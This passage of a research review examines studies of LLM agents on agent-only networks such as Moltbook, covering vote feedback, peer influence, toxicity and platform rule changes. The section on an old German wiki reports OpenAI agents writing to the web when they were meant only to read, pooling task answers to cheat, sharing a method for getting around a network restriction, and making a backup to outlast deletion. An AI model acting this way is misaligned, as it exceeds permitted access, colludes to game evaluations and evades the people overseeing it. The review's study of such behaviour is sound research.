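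That decline is smaller than the fall from 0.345 to 0.256, but it covers only a week, and minting posts could account for the rest. A string of code has very little in common with a description such as "a curious companion who loves astronomy". Suppose its similarity is 0.05, while the agent's ordinary posts stay at 0.345. If 30% of the posts after the best one were minting posts, the average would be 0.7 × 0.345 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.257. This is very close to the value Feng and colleagues found, even though the agent's ordinary posts have not changed.

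At least by this measure, agents' posts and comments were only weakly tied to their own descriptions to begin with, so the agents had little identity to lose. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.49, about the same as the averages for agents' own descriptions.

A fair version of both analyses would use Li and colleagues' shuffle. A researcher would remove each agent's minting posts, pick another of its posts at random and treat that post as the best one. If posting rises or similarity falls just as much around these random posts, the votes didn't cause the change. Without this comparison, *MoltNet*'s figures are not good evidence that agents respond to feedback, but they don't rule it out.

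### What the votes consist of

Approval on Moltbook is thin, and disapproval hardly exists. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted the following votes:

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number crawled | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Posts on Moltbook received one downvote for every 163 upvotes, and 99.1% of them received no downvotes. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 10–20% of votes on Reddit are downvotes. Votes may be scarce on Moltbook partly because its instructions at first only encouraged agents to vote, without making it a step in their routine.

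The "bottom" posts in the Net Progress test were therefore mostly posts that other agents had ignored, and very few can have been posts they disliked. Li and colleagues' data can hardly have contained enough disapproval to test their claim that agents carry on regardless of "approval or disapproval". When agents did object to something, they wrote about it. Feng and colleagues found 217 posts that directly condemned the minting wave, none of which would count as a downvote.

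Upvotes were also concentrated on a few posts. Li, Ma and colleagues cite an analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A typical window of ten posts therefore contains at most one hit, and at least two of its "top three" did no better than the rest. This makes any response to feedback even harder to detect.

### What earns upvotes

An agent can learn what to write from its votes only if the votes depend on what it writes. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that they don't. Upvotes have a correlation of only 0.063 with a post's word count and 0.018 with whether it contains a link. Only the number of comments has a noticeable correlation with upvotes, at 0.317. Their explanation is that a post with a few early votes becomes more visible as it moves up the feed, gets comments and then collects more votes.

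These correlations probably understate the role of content, because a few extreme posts can hide a pattern among the others. One post had 7,858 upvotes, while most had none. Longer posts were much more likely to get a reaction in the same crawl, where 84.8% of posts with more than 500 words drew some engagement, compared with 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found that posts tend to score higher when they resemble others in the same submolt. They analysed 348,212 posts from 42 submolts and measured each post's conformity as the similarity between its embedding and the centroid of all other posts in that submolt in the same week. They estimated how log(1 + score) varied with conformity, controlling for the length of the post, how long the agent had been active, and the submolt and week. The coefficient was 0.28, and it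 fell to 0.0008 when they shuffled the scores within each submolt, so the link is not due to chance.

The association between conformity and score is small, though. A coefficient of 0.28 means that going from no similarity to perfect similarity multiplies 1 + score by e^0.28, or about 1.32, and real posts differ much less than that. If a post with a score of 2 became more typical of its submolt, raising its conformity from 0.4 to 0.6, its expected score would be about 2.2. Li, Han and colleagues call conformity the strongest correlate of a post's score because it has the largest coefficient, but the variables' units aren't comparable. One unit of conformity covers nearly the whole possible range, while one unit of log length only makes a post 2.7 times as long.

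The two findings are compatible because content has some relation to votes, but a single agent would struggle to notice it from its own few posts. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) found a raw pattern in the opposite direction, with more feedback for posts that had a low affinity with their submolt. Those posts also tended to be longer and to end with a question. The advantage was no longer consistent once the study compared each author's posts with that author's usual results. One possible explanation is that agents that post across many submolts have more followers.

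Other differences are larger. In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, posts that explained how to do something averaged 15.6 upvotes, compared with 9.0 for posts about concepts and 6.4 for everything else. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, used comments and upvotes to judge how other agents received 357 posts about science and research. Reflections on the consciousness, existence and ethics of AI agents were received well, while posts about human culture got less attention. An agent seeking upvotes might therefore get more by writing practical guides or reflecting on consciousness, but none of these studies shows that any agent noticed this.

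In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, questions earned significantly more upvotes than statements, yet agents made 11.4 statements for every question. This suggests that votes have little influence on what agents write, since questions should otherwise have become more common, but the study did not measure whether they did. It attributes the rarity of questions to developers training models to give confident, informative answers.

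Li and colleagues' null result is evidence that agents don't simply repeat whatever has just got votes, at least where their posts had received any. An agent that did this would have scored above the shuffled baseline even if the votes were pure luck, because it would still have moved towards its own lucky posts. The result is much weaker evidence about agents that interpret feedback carefully. Votes were only weakly linked to content, so a careful agent would have correctly concluded that its scores carried little information, and would have had little reason to change what it posted.

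### How people respond to votes and awards

Li and colleagues contrast Moltbook's agents with humans, who often adapt to feedback. They did not run their test on a human forum, so Net Progress on Reddit is unknown. Other studies of people have found mostly modest effects that vary with the kind of feedback.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments on a news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. This shows that people follow other people's votes, but not that authors write differently after getting an upvote.

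Simulated agents may also be influenced by a post's popularity. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), agents could like, repost or quote a post, or just read it. They engaged more often with posts that already had more engagement. The study did not assign popularity at random, so this may be partly because some posts were more appealing from the start.

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) matched comments on four large news sites that were similar in quality and written by people with similar histories, but had received different votes. Commenters who were voted down went on to write more, and their later comments were worse. Upvotes did not lead people to write more or better comments. Commenters who received no votes were the most likely to leave.

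If agents behaved like the people in that study, a test based on upvotes would find almost nothing. Their response would appear after downvotes, which are rare on Moltbook, and in whether they stayed or left, which Net Progress leaves out.

Likes do seem to affect when people post. *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people. The timing of the posts fitted a model in which people learn how much reward posting brings and space their posts accordingly. The researchers also controlled the likes in an online experiment with 176 participants and confirmed that likes changed behaviour.

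*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) compared Reddit users who had received positive feedback with similar users who had not, using 11 million posts from four months. Those who had received it made about 2% more posts per day, and their posts scored 57% higher. The researchers could match users only on what they could observe, so unobserved traits such as talent or enthusiasm may explain some of the difference.

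Experiments avoid that problem, but two on Reddit had conflicting results. Burtch, He and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, gave anonymous awards to randomly chosen users. The recipients posted more often and at greater length, and their new posts were more similar to their earlier ones. This is close to the effect that Net Progress tests for in agents.

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, found no such increase. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they selected 2,442 contributions by fairly inexperienced users and randomly assigned them to nine conditions. In eight, the author received an award worth a dollar with a short message. The sender appeared to be either a human or a bot, and the message either praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that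 the award came from a lottery. In the ninth, the author received nothing.

No type of award increased the number or total length of contributions over the next twelve hours. Lottery awards from a bot were followed by fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009). The researchers did not correct these figures for the many comparisons they made, so the decreases may be due to chance.

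Oda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. The earlier experiment had about three times as many people per condition, and Reddit has since replaced its award system with a more commercial one. A named award with a message may also have looked like an invitation to chat, and many recipients wrote back to thank the sender.

They also face the same uncertainty as researchers on Moltbook, since they don't know who saw the award. Among people who had replied, those praised by a human for their moral integrity did write more than the control group (p = 0.042). But people who answer messages from strangers are probably more active in the first place.

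People's responses to feedback are therefore weaker and less consistent than Li and colleagues imply. Some experiments with people find no effect, and effects such as a 2% rise in posting took millions of posts to detect. A response that small among Moltbook's agents could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have assigned votes at random to agents on Moltbook or any other live agent-only network. The experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would pick new posts at random, use a set of accounts to upvote a randomly chosen half of them, and compare what the agents posted next. Random assignment would make the two groups the same on average in owners' interests, agents' drift and post quality. The researcher would also have to find out whether the agents had fetched their scores, perhaps by running some of the agents. Otherwise a null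 result could mean either that the agents ignored the votes or that they never saw them.

The closest study so far is a laboratory test, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026). Groups of twelve agents went through six rounds of posting and voting on questions of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content. In one condition, each agent saw five posts by other agents from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the control condition, each agent saw only the topic. The researchers tested seven small and medium-sized open models this way.

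The wording of the agents' final posts became slightly more alike with the ranked feed. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose by 0.008 in the main set of models and by 0.011 in a set of larger ones. Both increases were statistically clear, but the votes may not have caused them. Agents in the control condition saw no posts by others, so reading other agents' posts could account for the entire difference. Usman and Williamson make the same point and propose adding a feed of unranked posts. Even that would show only how votes affect readers by changing which posts they see. To learn whether approval changes what an author posts, researchers would have to show agents randomly assigned scores for their own posts.

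## Observational tests of influence between agents

Other agents' posts reach an agent's context more reliably than votes do, so posts should be more likely to change what the agent does next. Some studies of live networks found no such influence and others found a lot. The results depend largely on whether the researchers followed individual agents or compared texts that appeared side by side.

### The comment event study

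Li and colleagues treated each comment on Moltbook as an event and asked whether the commenter's own posts then moved towards the post it had commented on. They took the 20 posts the agent had published just before the comment and the 20 it published just after, and calculated the average cosine similarity of each set to the target post. Their measure of influence is the difference:

Δ = (similarity of the next 20 posts to the target) − (similarity of the previous 20 posts to the target)

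Suppose an agent that mostly writes about birds comments on a post about tides. Its previous 20 posts have an average similarity of 0.15 to that post and its next 20 average 0.19, so Δ is 0.04 and the agent has moved towards tides. But a storm in the news might have led many agents on Moltbook to write about tides that day. To allow for this, Li and colleagues also calculated Δ for random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on.

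The values of Δ centred on zero and largely overlapped with those for the random posts. After commenting on a post, an agent was as likely to move away from it as towards it. Comparing short word sequences gave the same result as comparing embeddings, so the agents don't seem to have picked up the post's phrasing either.

This is good evidence that a single comment seldom redirects a busy agent's next 20 posts. Few people would pass such a test, though, since someone who comments on an article about tides doesn't usually write about tides for the next month. If the agent wrote one follow-up about tides, with a similarity of 0.65, and 19 posts about birds as before, its average similarity would rise by only 0.025.

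The random posts are also an imperfect comparison, because the agent may have read some of them without commenting. If reading is enough to influence an agent, both sets of results include that influence, and the test measures only what commenting adds. Agents probably also comment on subjects they have recently been writing about. Such interests fade, which would push Δ below zero for the posts they commented on but not for the random ones, and could hide a small positive influence.

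Like the test of votes, this test mainly describes very active agents, because filling two windows takes 40 posts. It also measures only the subjects and wording of posts, so it would not detect a fact an agent learned from a thread or a change in the agent's behavior outside Moltbook.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents' posts became more like the rest of the site's over time. For every agent with at least ten posts, they compared the centroid of the earlier half of its posts with that of the later half. Most agents changed only modestly and in no common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as towards it. The agents could still have been adapting to their own submolts, because movements towards dozens of different communities would largely cancel out in a site-wide average.

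### How submolts grew apart

Li, Han and colleagues examined submolts over a much longer period in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, which also found that posts typical of their submolt scored slightly higher. Their archive covers 100 days from 27 January and has 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments by about 179,000 agents in 8,683 submolts. They analysed 42 submolts that had enough members and steady activity, leaving out the catch-all m/general.

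They first compared vocabularies by measuring, each week, how differently each pair of submolts used the 10,000 most common words. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if both communities use every word equally often and grows as their word use differs more. The average rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last. Divergence increased in 816 of the 861 pairs, and the increase was statistically significant in 443.

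Some of that rise may be an artefact, because divergence also goes up when samples shrink. Two communities with the same vocabulary will seem to differ if each writes only a dozen posts in a week, because chance decides which of the rarer words appear. The paper's robustness tests cover the similarity of posts and the link to votes, but not this measure. The paper's dates also don't quite match. A hundred days from 27 January end on 6 May, but the analysis runs to the 22nd week of the year, at the end of May.

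Posts became more alike in 23 of the 42 submolts, significantly so in 12, but significantly less alike in eight. Specialised submolts converged most, led by m/usdc, which is named after a digital currency. On average, similarity within a submolt rose by 0.004 a week, while similarity among posts drawn at random from all 42 fell by 0.003. When Li, Han and colleagues divided each submolt's posts into five topics, similarity still rose in 103 of 170 cases, though significantly in only 27, so narrowing topics did not fully explain the convergence.

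Li, Han and colleagues concluded that this pattern came from changes in which agents were members, and that individual agents had hardly changed. On a human forum, the same pattern would suggest that members were learning the local way of writing.

### Selection or adaptation

A community can change a great deal through selection alone. Suppose a gardening submolt has ten agents. Six write posts with a similarity of 0.6 to the submolt's centroid, and four mostly advertise a token and have a similarity of 0.2. The average is 0.44. If the four advertisers leave, the average rises to 0.6, although the other six write as before. The centroid would also shift, which would raise the average a little more. If only gardeners join afterwards, the submolt will still appear to have strong local customs, even if none of its agents learned them there.

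To find out whether members also adapt, Li, Han and colleagues followed agents that were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, since these had the most time to pick up local habits. In most of the 31 submolts with enough of these agents, they did not grow noticeably more alike, and often grew less alike. None of the submolts that converged as a whole showed significant convergence among these long-standing members.

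This is fairly strong evidence against slow adaptation over weeks. It is not conclusive, because trends are harder to detect in a smaller group, and agents that keep posting for ten weeks may be the ones with the most rigid instructions.

Newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the community they joined. Li, Han and colleagues compared the first posts of agents that arrived after the fourth week with the centroid of the submolt they posted in and with that of another submolt picked at random. Across 21,849 pairs of newcomer and submolt, the average similarity was 0.47 to the chosen submolt and 0.34 to the other one. The chosen submolt was the closer match in 41 of 42 communities. Li, Han and colleagues call this selective attraction, meaning that agents join communities whose language already resembles their own.

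A first post that fits a submolt's style doesn't show that the agent would have written that way anyway. People pick up a community's vocabulary over months, but an LLM agent can read a submolt's recent posts and imitate them seconds later, so it may have adapted before its first post. The submolt's name alone might be enough for it to adapt.

Li, Han and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at the agents' public descriptions, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted. Even 1,237 agents with vague descriptions, such as "An autonomous agent powered by AI", matched their chosen submolt better than a random one, by 0.10. The researchers take this as evidence that more than declared interests attracts agents to a submolt. Tailoring explains the match at least as easily, because an agent with no particular interests that decides to post in m/cybersecurity will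 probably write about cybersecurity. The paper acknowledges that the agents' private instructions could also explain the match.

The third piece of evidence is that agents that conformed more stayed active longer. Those with above-median conformity remained active for 3.69 weeks, compared with 3.40 weeks for the rest, and published 8.1 posts a week instead of 6.8. The difference in time is only two days, and the conformity measure may exaggerate it, because it compares each post with the average of all other posts in the submolt that week, including those by the same author. Very active agents could therefore appear to conform without resembling anyone else. For example, an agent that writes 30 of the week's 100 posts in one style pulls the average towards that style.

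Submolts with a larger share of newcomers converged less, which fits the selection account poorly. If well-matched newcomers were driving convergence, one would expect these submolts to converge more. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that a stable core helps a community settle into its own style, but in their own analysis the stable core did not converge.

Agents on Moltbook probably don't absorb a community's style gradually, as people do. They may still adjust to it each time they post and then forget it.

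### Why similar neighbours need not have influenced each other

Other researchers have studied pairs of agents that follow or reply to each other. Connected agents tend to be alike, but such similarity is weak evidence of influence in any social network, whether or not its members are LLMs.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) discusses why a boy called Ian might follow his friend Joey off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired him. Or the two may have become friends because they both like roller coasters, and the same love of thrills makes them both jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Holding Joey back would help to keep Ian on the bridge if Joey had inspired him, but not if either of the other explanations were true.

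Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to connect. Shalizi and Thomas proved that if people connect because of traits that researchers can't observe, and those traits also affect their behaviour, observational data can't separate homophily from influence without strong assumptions. This is true even when researchers know who acted first.

Suppose half the agents on a site have owners who work in computer security, half have owners who are musicians, and agents follow only agents of the same type. On any day, a security agent has a 40% chance of posting about data leaks and a music agent has a 2% chance, whatever anyone else posts. Agent A follows agent B. If B posted about leaks yesterday, B is almost certainly a security agent, and so is A, which gives A a 38% chance of posting about leaks today. If B did not post about leaks, A's chance is only 16%. B's post seems to more than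 double A's chance, although A may never have read it.

A researcher who knew the owners' jobs could compare security agents only with other security agents, and the apparent influence would disappear. But on Moltbook the persona files are private, and the public descriptions don't reliably indicate what agents post. The underlying model is another hidden trait agents can share, and agents that run on the same model may react to the same news in the same way.

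Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, tried to get around this problem by measuring how similarity changed after agents connected. They studied 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai between April 2023 and May 2024. Agents there have a memory of their own past posts and actions, and most start with a "backstory" from their creator. Agents that followed each other were already more alike than random pairs when they connected. Their similarity then grew about sixfold over a year, which Hashemi and Macy regard as consistent with social influence. The same happened among 4,805 agents with no backstory, so similar backstories can't be the whole explanation.

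The sixfold rise in cosine similarity could have other causes. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so it must have started at 0.17 or less. Hashemi and Macy represent each agent by the average embedding of its posts. Averages of only a few posts are noisy, which makes agents look less alike, so similarity may rise simply because agents accumulate posts. Chirper.ai as a whole may also have drifted towards a few shared subjects. The same curve for pairs of agents that never connected would help to show whether connected agents influenced each other, but the only comparison they published is between agents with and without backstories.

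### Conflict, sentiment and toxicity in threads

Three large studies found that hostile, negative or toxic texts tend to get replies of the same kind. An agent may answer an angry post angrily because earlier exchanges have made it more hostile, or because almost any model would answer that post angrily. In the second case, the post has influenced one comment, and the agent may be friendly in the next thread. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to check how the agent behaves in that next thread, and none of the three studies reports doing so.

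Feng and colleagues used an LLM to label Moltbook posts and comments as hostile if they attacked another agent. Of the comments on hostile posts, 13.7% were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. The share of hostile replies also rose from 11.1% to 25.9% when an early comment was hostile. The researchers call this contagion.

Some of the increase probably comes from a post's subject rather than its tone. Readers who respond harshly to a post accusing another agent of running a scam might be just as harsh about a calmly worded post on the same scam. Hostile posts may also be more common in submolts where everyone is harsher. Still, most hostile comments received no reply, and most replies to the rest were neutral, so quarrels rarely escalated.

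Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, measured tone more broadly. They used a program to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. The program agreed with human labels in 84% of 300 test cases. The tone of replies depended on the tone of the text they answered:

| Text answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
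|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| All comments | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |

In the study by Ben Chaabane and colleagues, agents tended to match the tone of the texts they answered, and they matched positive texts even more than negative ones. Negative replies were ten percentage points more common after negative texts than among comments in general, and positive replies were about ten points less common. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the replies, the share of negative replies to negative texts fell from 29.7% to 19.6%, so the link is not due to chance. The researchers conclude that agents neutralise negativity, because negative texts mostly got neutral replies, but neutral replies were no more common after negative texts than among comments in general.

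A few accounts may be responsible for part of the effect. Without the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies to negative texts falls to 23.5%.

The study also tested for influence from one day to the next. The average tone of a day's posts correlated at 0.55 with the tone of the same day's comments and at 0.54 with that of the next day's. Ben chaabane and colleagues had expected a stronger next-day correlation if sentiment spread over time, and they conclude that agents respond mainly to the immediate conversation. The test is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be true. Many agents visit Moltbook several times a day, so even a lasting influence would begin to show on the same day. And if the site's overall tone changes slowly, the two correlations will be similar whether or not agents influence each other.

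The longest record is of toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise harmful language, and again comes from Chirper.ai. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) reconstructed the activity of about 75,000 agents and scored about 8 million English texts for toxicity. They could not see what agents had read, so they counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on that post. Agents were more likely to write toxic comments in response to toxic posts. The probability that an agent had written at least one toxic comment also rose with the number of posts it had commented on, reaching 100% by about 150 posts. Coppolillo and colleagues interpret this rise as an effect of repeated exposure.

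The rise would occur even without such an effect. If each comment had a 5% chance of being toxic, whatever the agent had seen before, the chance of at least one toxic comment would be 40% after 10 comments, 92% after 50, and more than 99.9% after 150. The study also reports that the number of toxic posts an agent has answered predicts with 87% accuracy whether it ever writes a toxic comment. This result has the same problem, because an agent that has answered many posts has had many chances to write a toxic comment.

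Toxic posts raised the probability of a toxic comment more than harmless posts did, and chance alone doesn't explain the difference. But agents chose which posts to answer, and an agent with an abrasive persona may seek out abrasive posts. Coppolillo and colleagues had an LLM read the owners' descriptions of their agents. About 68% of the agents with toxic comments had no explicit instruction to produce toxic content. An owner can still encourage abuse without asking for it, for example by describing an agent as a ruthless debater who never apologises. The models behind the agents also differ in how readily they produce abuse.

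Coppolillo and colleagues distinguish agents that are toxic when provoked from agents that are toxic spontaneously. They calculate the share of toxic posts that an agent answered with a toxic comment, and the share of its toxic comments that answered harmless posts. The two shares are strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which they take as a sign of two kinds of agent. Much of that correlation results from how the shares are defined. An agent with a single toxic comment counts as entirely spontaneous if the comment answered a harmless post and entirely provoked if it answered a toxic one.

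Coppolillo and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect of toxic posts lasts or whether agents recover after a period of harmless ones. Their data might help answer this, because if toxic posts change agents, the agents should reply more toxically to harmless posts after seeing toxic ones than they did before. A controlled experiment would be more convincing, and *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that runs the same thread with either a toxic or a neutral first reply.

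### The token-minting wave

The minting posts that may have distorted *MoltNet*'s results on rewards belonged to mbc-20, a token system modelled on one for Bitcoin. Feng and colleagues report that 356,389 of these posts appeared on 9 February, making up 96% of that day's posts and about 60% of all the minting posts in their data.

The wave of minting posts could have come from agents copying each other or from their owners. An agent could read a minting post, work out that the code claims tokens, and publish its own. The code is easy to copy because it has a fixed format. But an owner who wants tokens could also tell an agent to post the code, or write a script that posts it without using a model. Owners have a clear motive, since they can hope to sell the tokens, while an agent has no obvious use for them.

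The volume also suggests that the posts didn't come from ordinary browsing. An agent that posted once at every 30-minute heartbeat would publish 48 posts a day, so that day's total would have required more than 7,400 agents minting around the clock. Moltbook had that many agents, but scripts running many accounts are a simpler explanation. Feng and colleagues also cite an analysis by Ning Li that traced many of the site's viral phenomena to humans.

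Some agents may still have copied others. Researchers could check when each account first minted, whether it had already commented on minting posts by then, and whether accounts with the same owner started at the same time. Feng and colleagues' data include the owner's X account for about a third of agents, so part of this check is already possible.

The reactions to the wave are better evidence of influence than the wave itself. Feng and colleagues examined 160 submolts unrelated to tokens and found minting posts in 47 of them. They also found 886 posts that discussed the wave in ordinary language, of which 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the data format of the code).

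No model could have learned about the mbc-20 wave in training, because it had only just happened. An agent that complained about it must have seen the posts, read about them or heard of them from its owner. Owners are very unlikely to have prompted all 305 complaints, so at least some agents probably changed what they posted because of other agents' posts, which is both peer influence and information transmission. Li and colleagues' event study could not have detected this, because their data end the day before the wave and their test excludes agents that complain in a post of their own without first commenting on a minting post.

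Feng and colleagues go further and describe the complaints as agents enforcing their communities' norms. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 affected submolts that discussed the wave and in 30 of the 60 unaffected ones, which they interpret as enforcement across community boundaries. But agents can read posts from all over the site, so an agent in an unaffected submolt may just have been reacting to the same spam. Agents could also have learned to object to spam from their training data, which includes many such complaints from human forums. Feng and colleagues do not show that the complaints made any agent stop minting.

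### Answers on an old wiki

The clearest case of agents using each other's messages outside a laboratory comes from a little-used German wiki. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026, four researchers described finding about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards, Satter reported for Reuters.

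The agents had timed tasks that required them to look up facts on the web, usually for five questions in a row. Their developers had meant them to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway, and from 24 May they posted lists of links useful for the tasks. In mid-June they began to address each other directly, ask for answers and pool results. Willison also connects the sharing with the time limits, since an agent that found an answer on the wiki could save time.

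Some evidence suggests that other agents used what they found on the wiki. On 20 June, one agent posted a method for getting around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that the method had worked. According to collusion.wiki, sharing allowed agents to use each other's work to cheat on their tasks. However, the researchers could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their internal reasoning or other actions. The second agent's success is self-reported, and OpenAI would have the records to check it.

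The need for agents to remember information limits learning on Moltbook. The wiki also removed this need, because pages stayed there for the next agent to find. When an administrator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

Researchers later found similar exchanges elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki, where agents left links to help each other, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

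Unlike most agents on Moltbook, these agents had a task, and another agent's message could contain the answer. A Moltbook agent that reads a post about consciousness rarely needs anything from it. The wiki is therefore good evidence that agents can pass on useful information without anyone having planned it. It provides little evidence of how often they do so, because the edit history doesn't show how many other agents read a page and ignored it.

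## Changes in platform rules and the part played by human owners

The agents on the German wiki shared answers although nobody had planned it. On Moltbook, people write much of the text that governs what agents do. Whoever runs the site can change the checklist that agents follow, and owners can edit persona files or dictate posts. Studies of both kinds of intervention show that agents' behaviour depends heavily on instructions, and that some of what looks like agent behaviour may come from people.

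### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered past versions of Moltbook's instructions from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They found 41 snapshots of three files from 30 January to 5 March: 27 of skill.md, 12 of the heartbeat.md checklist, and two of rules.md, a list of limits. They compared each snapshot with the previous one and found six changes. They then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, except the last, for which they had only four days of data afterward.

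| Date | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours or more | Median time to first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds; posts with comments fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
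| 14 February | No crypto promotion in m/general, the main submolt | Daily crypto posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Daily posts rose by 160%; share of spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in their checklist. Agents probably do mostly follow their checklists, but these six comparisons are weaker evidence of this than the percentages make them seem.

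### Limits on the server and instructions to the agent

A limit that Moltbook's server enforces works whether or not the agent responds to it. If the server refuses an agent's fourth post, the agent publishes less even if its model has never read the rule, and a simple script would also publish less. An instruction works only if the agent fetches it and the model follows it, so only instructions can show how sensitive agents are to text. Zerhoudi and colleagues count the crypto ban and the March redesign among the hard constraints, but the passages they quote from both are instructions.

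Writing a limit into a file also doesn't guarantee that the server enforces it. Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts published about 118,000 comments on 5 February, five days after the limit of 100 a day appeared. The limit didn't stop these accounts, which may be why Zerhoudi and colleagues found no effect, though they suggest instead that a later influx of agents hid the effect.

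The 88% fall in new agents' activity is also hard to attribute to the limits. The average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96, but posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. Comments, which made up essentially all the other actions, therefore fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments could cause that drop only if a few accounts had been writing hundreds or thousands of comments each while most new agents wrote none. In that case the cap didn't affect the typical new agent.

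Another possibility is that different kinds of accounts joined. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629 between the two weeks, and the second week included the token-minting wave. Accounts created for minting would post without commenting, so their arrival would lower the average even if no agent changed its behavior. The average of 3.57 posts is also above the limit of three, so some agents must have exceeded the cap, unless their first day of activity fell outside the first 24 hours after they registered.

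The crypto ban is a better test of the effect of instructions, but that effect looks much smaller after accounting for the fall in other posts. Crypto posts in m/general fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Other posts therefore fell from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or by 79%. If crypto posts had fallen by the same percentage, there would have been about 5,100 a day. Compared with that figure, the ban reduced them by about 18%.

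The share of crypto posts had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. Agents may have taken time to pick up the ban, which was in skill.md and not in the checklist they fetched at each visit, or interest in tokens may have been fading. The share rebounded to 53.1% the following week.

### Whether agents upvoted once the checklist included it

The March redesign should be the best test of the claim about checklists. It replaced eight steps with four, made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, and added the instruction "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". Earlier versions of skill.md had only recommended upvoting. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that upvoting was "never performed until it became an explicit heartbeat step".

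The paper's own figures contradict this. The share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% before the redesign to 60.9% after it. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, which the paper presents as a 10.7% increase, though it is less than half a percentage point. The new first priority did not bring authors back to their threads either. They took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it.

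These figures don't prove that agents ignored the new steps. The newest posts had less time to collect votes before the crawl ended. The date of the redesign is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues put it at around 1 March, but they split the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new checklist. If agents had been using the new version for several days by then, the "before" figures include some of its effect.

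The 48% fall in posting is the strongest sign that agents followed the new text. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it to the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". If they are right, soft guidance produced one of the largest effects in their study. But posting had surged after 25 February, so some of the fall may have been the end of that surge. The 17,616 posts a day after the redesign were still well above the 12,176 before the surge.

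### Overlapping changes and the missing control group

Several of the seven-day windows overlap. The week after the 5 February change includes the limits on new agents and much of the minting wave. Large numbers of unanswered minting posts could explain why the share of posts with comments fell so far, whether or not agents were visiting more often. The week before the limits includes part of the Moltbook outage that began on 31 January after a security breach.

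The change of 25 February combined puzzles with looser rules on following, so the data can't separate their effects. The puzzles may also have started earlier, since 60.3% of posts in the week before the change already had the status "verified" and 28.7% were "pending". The archive gives the date of a rule's text, which may differ from the date the server began to apply the rule.

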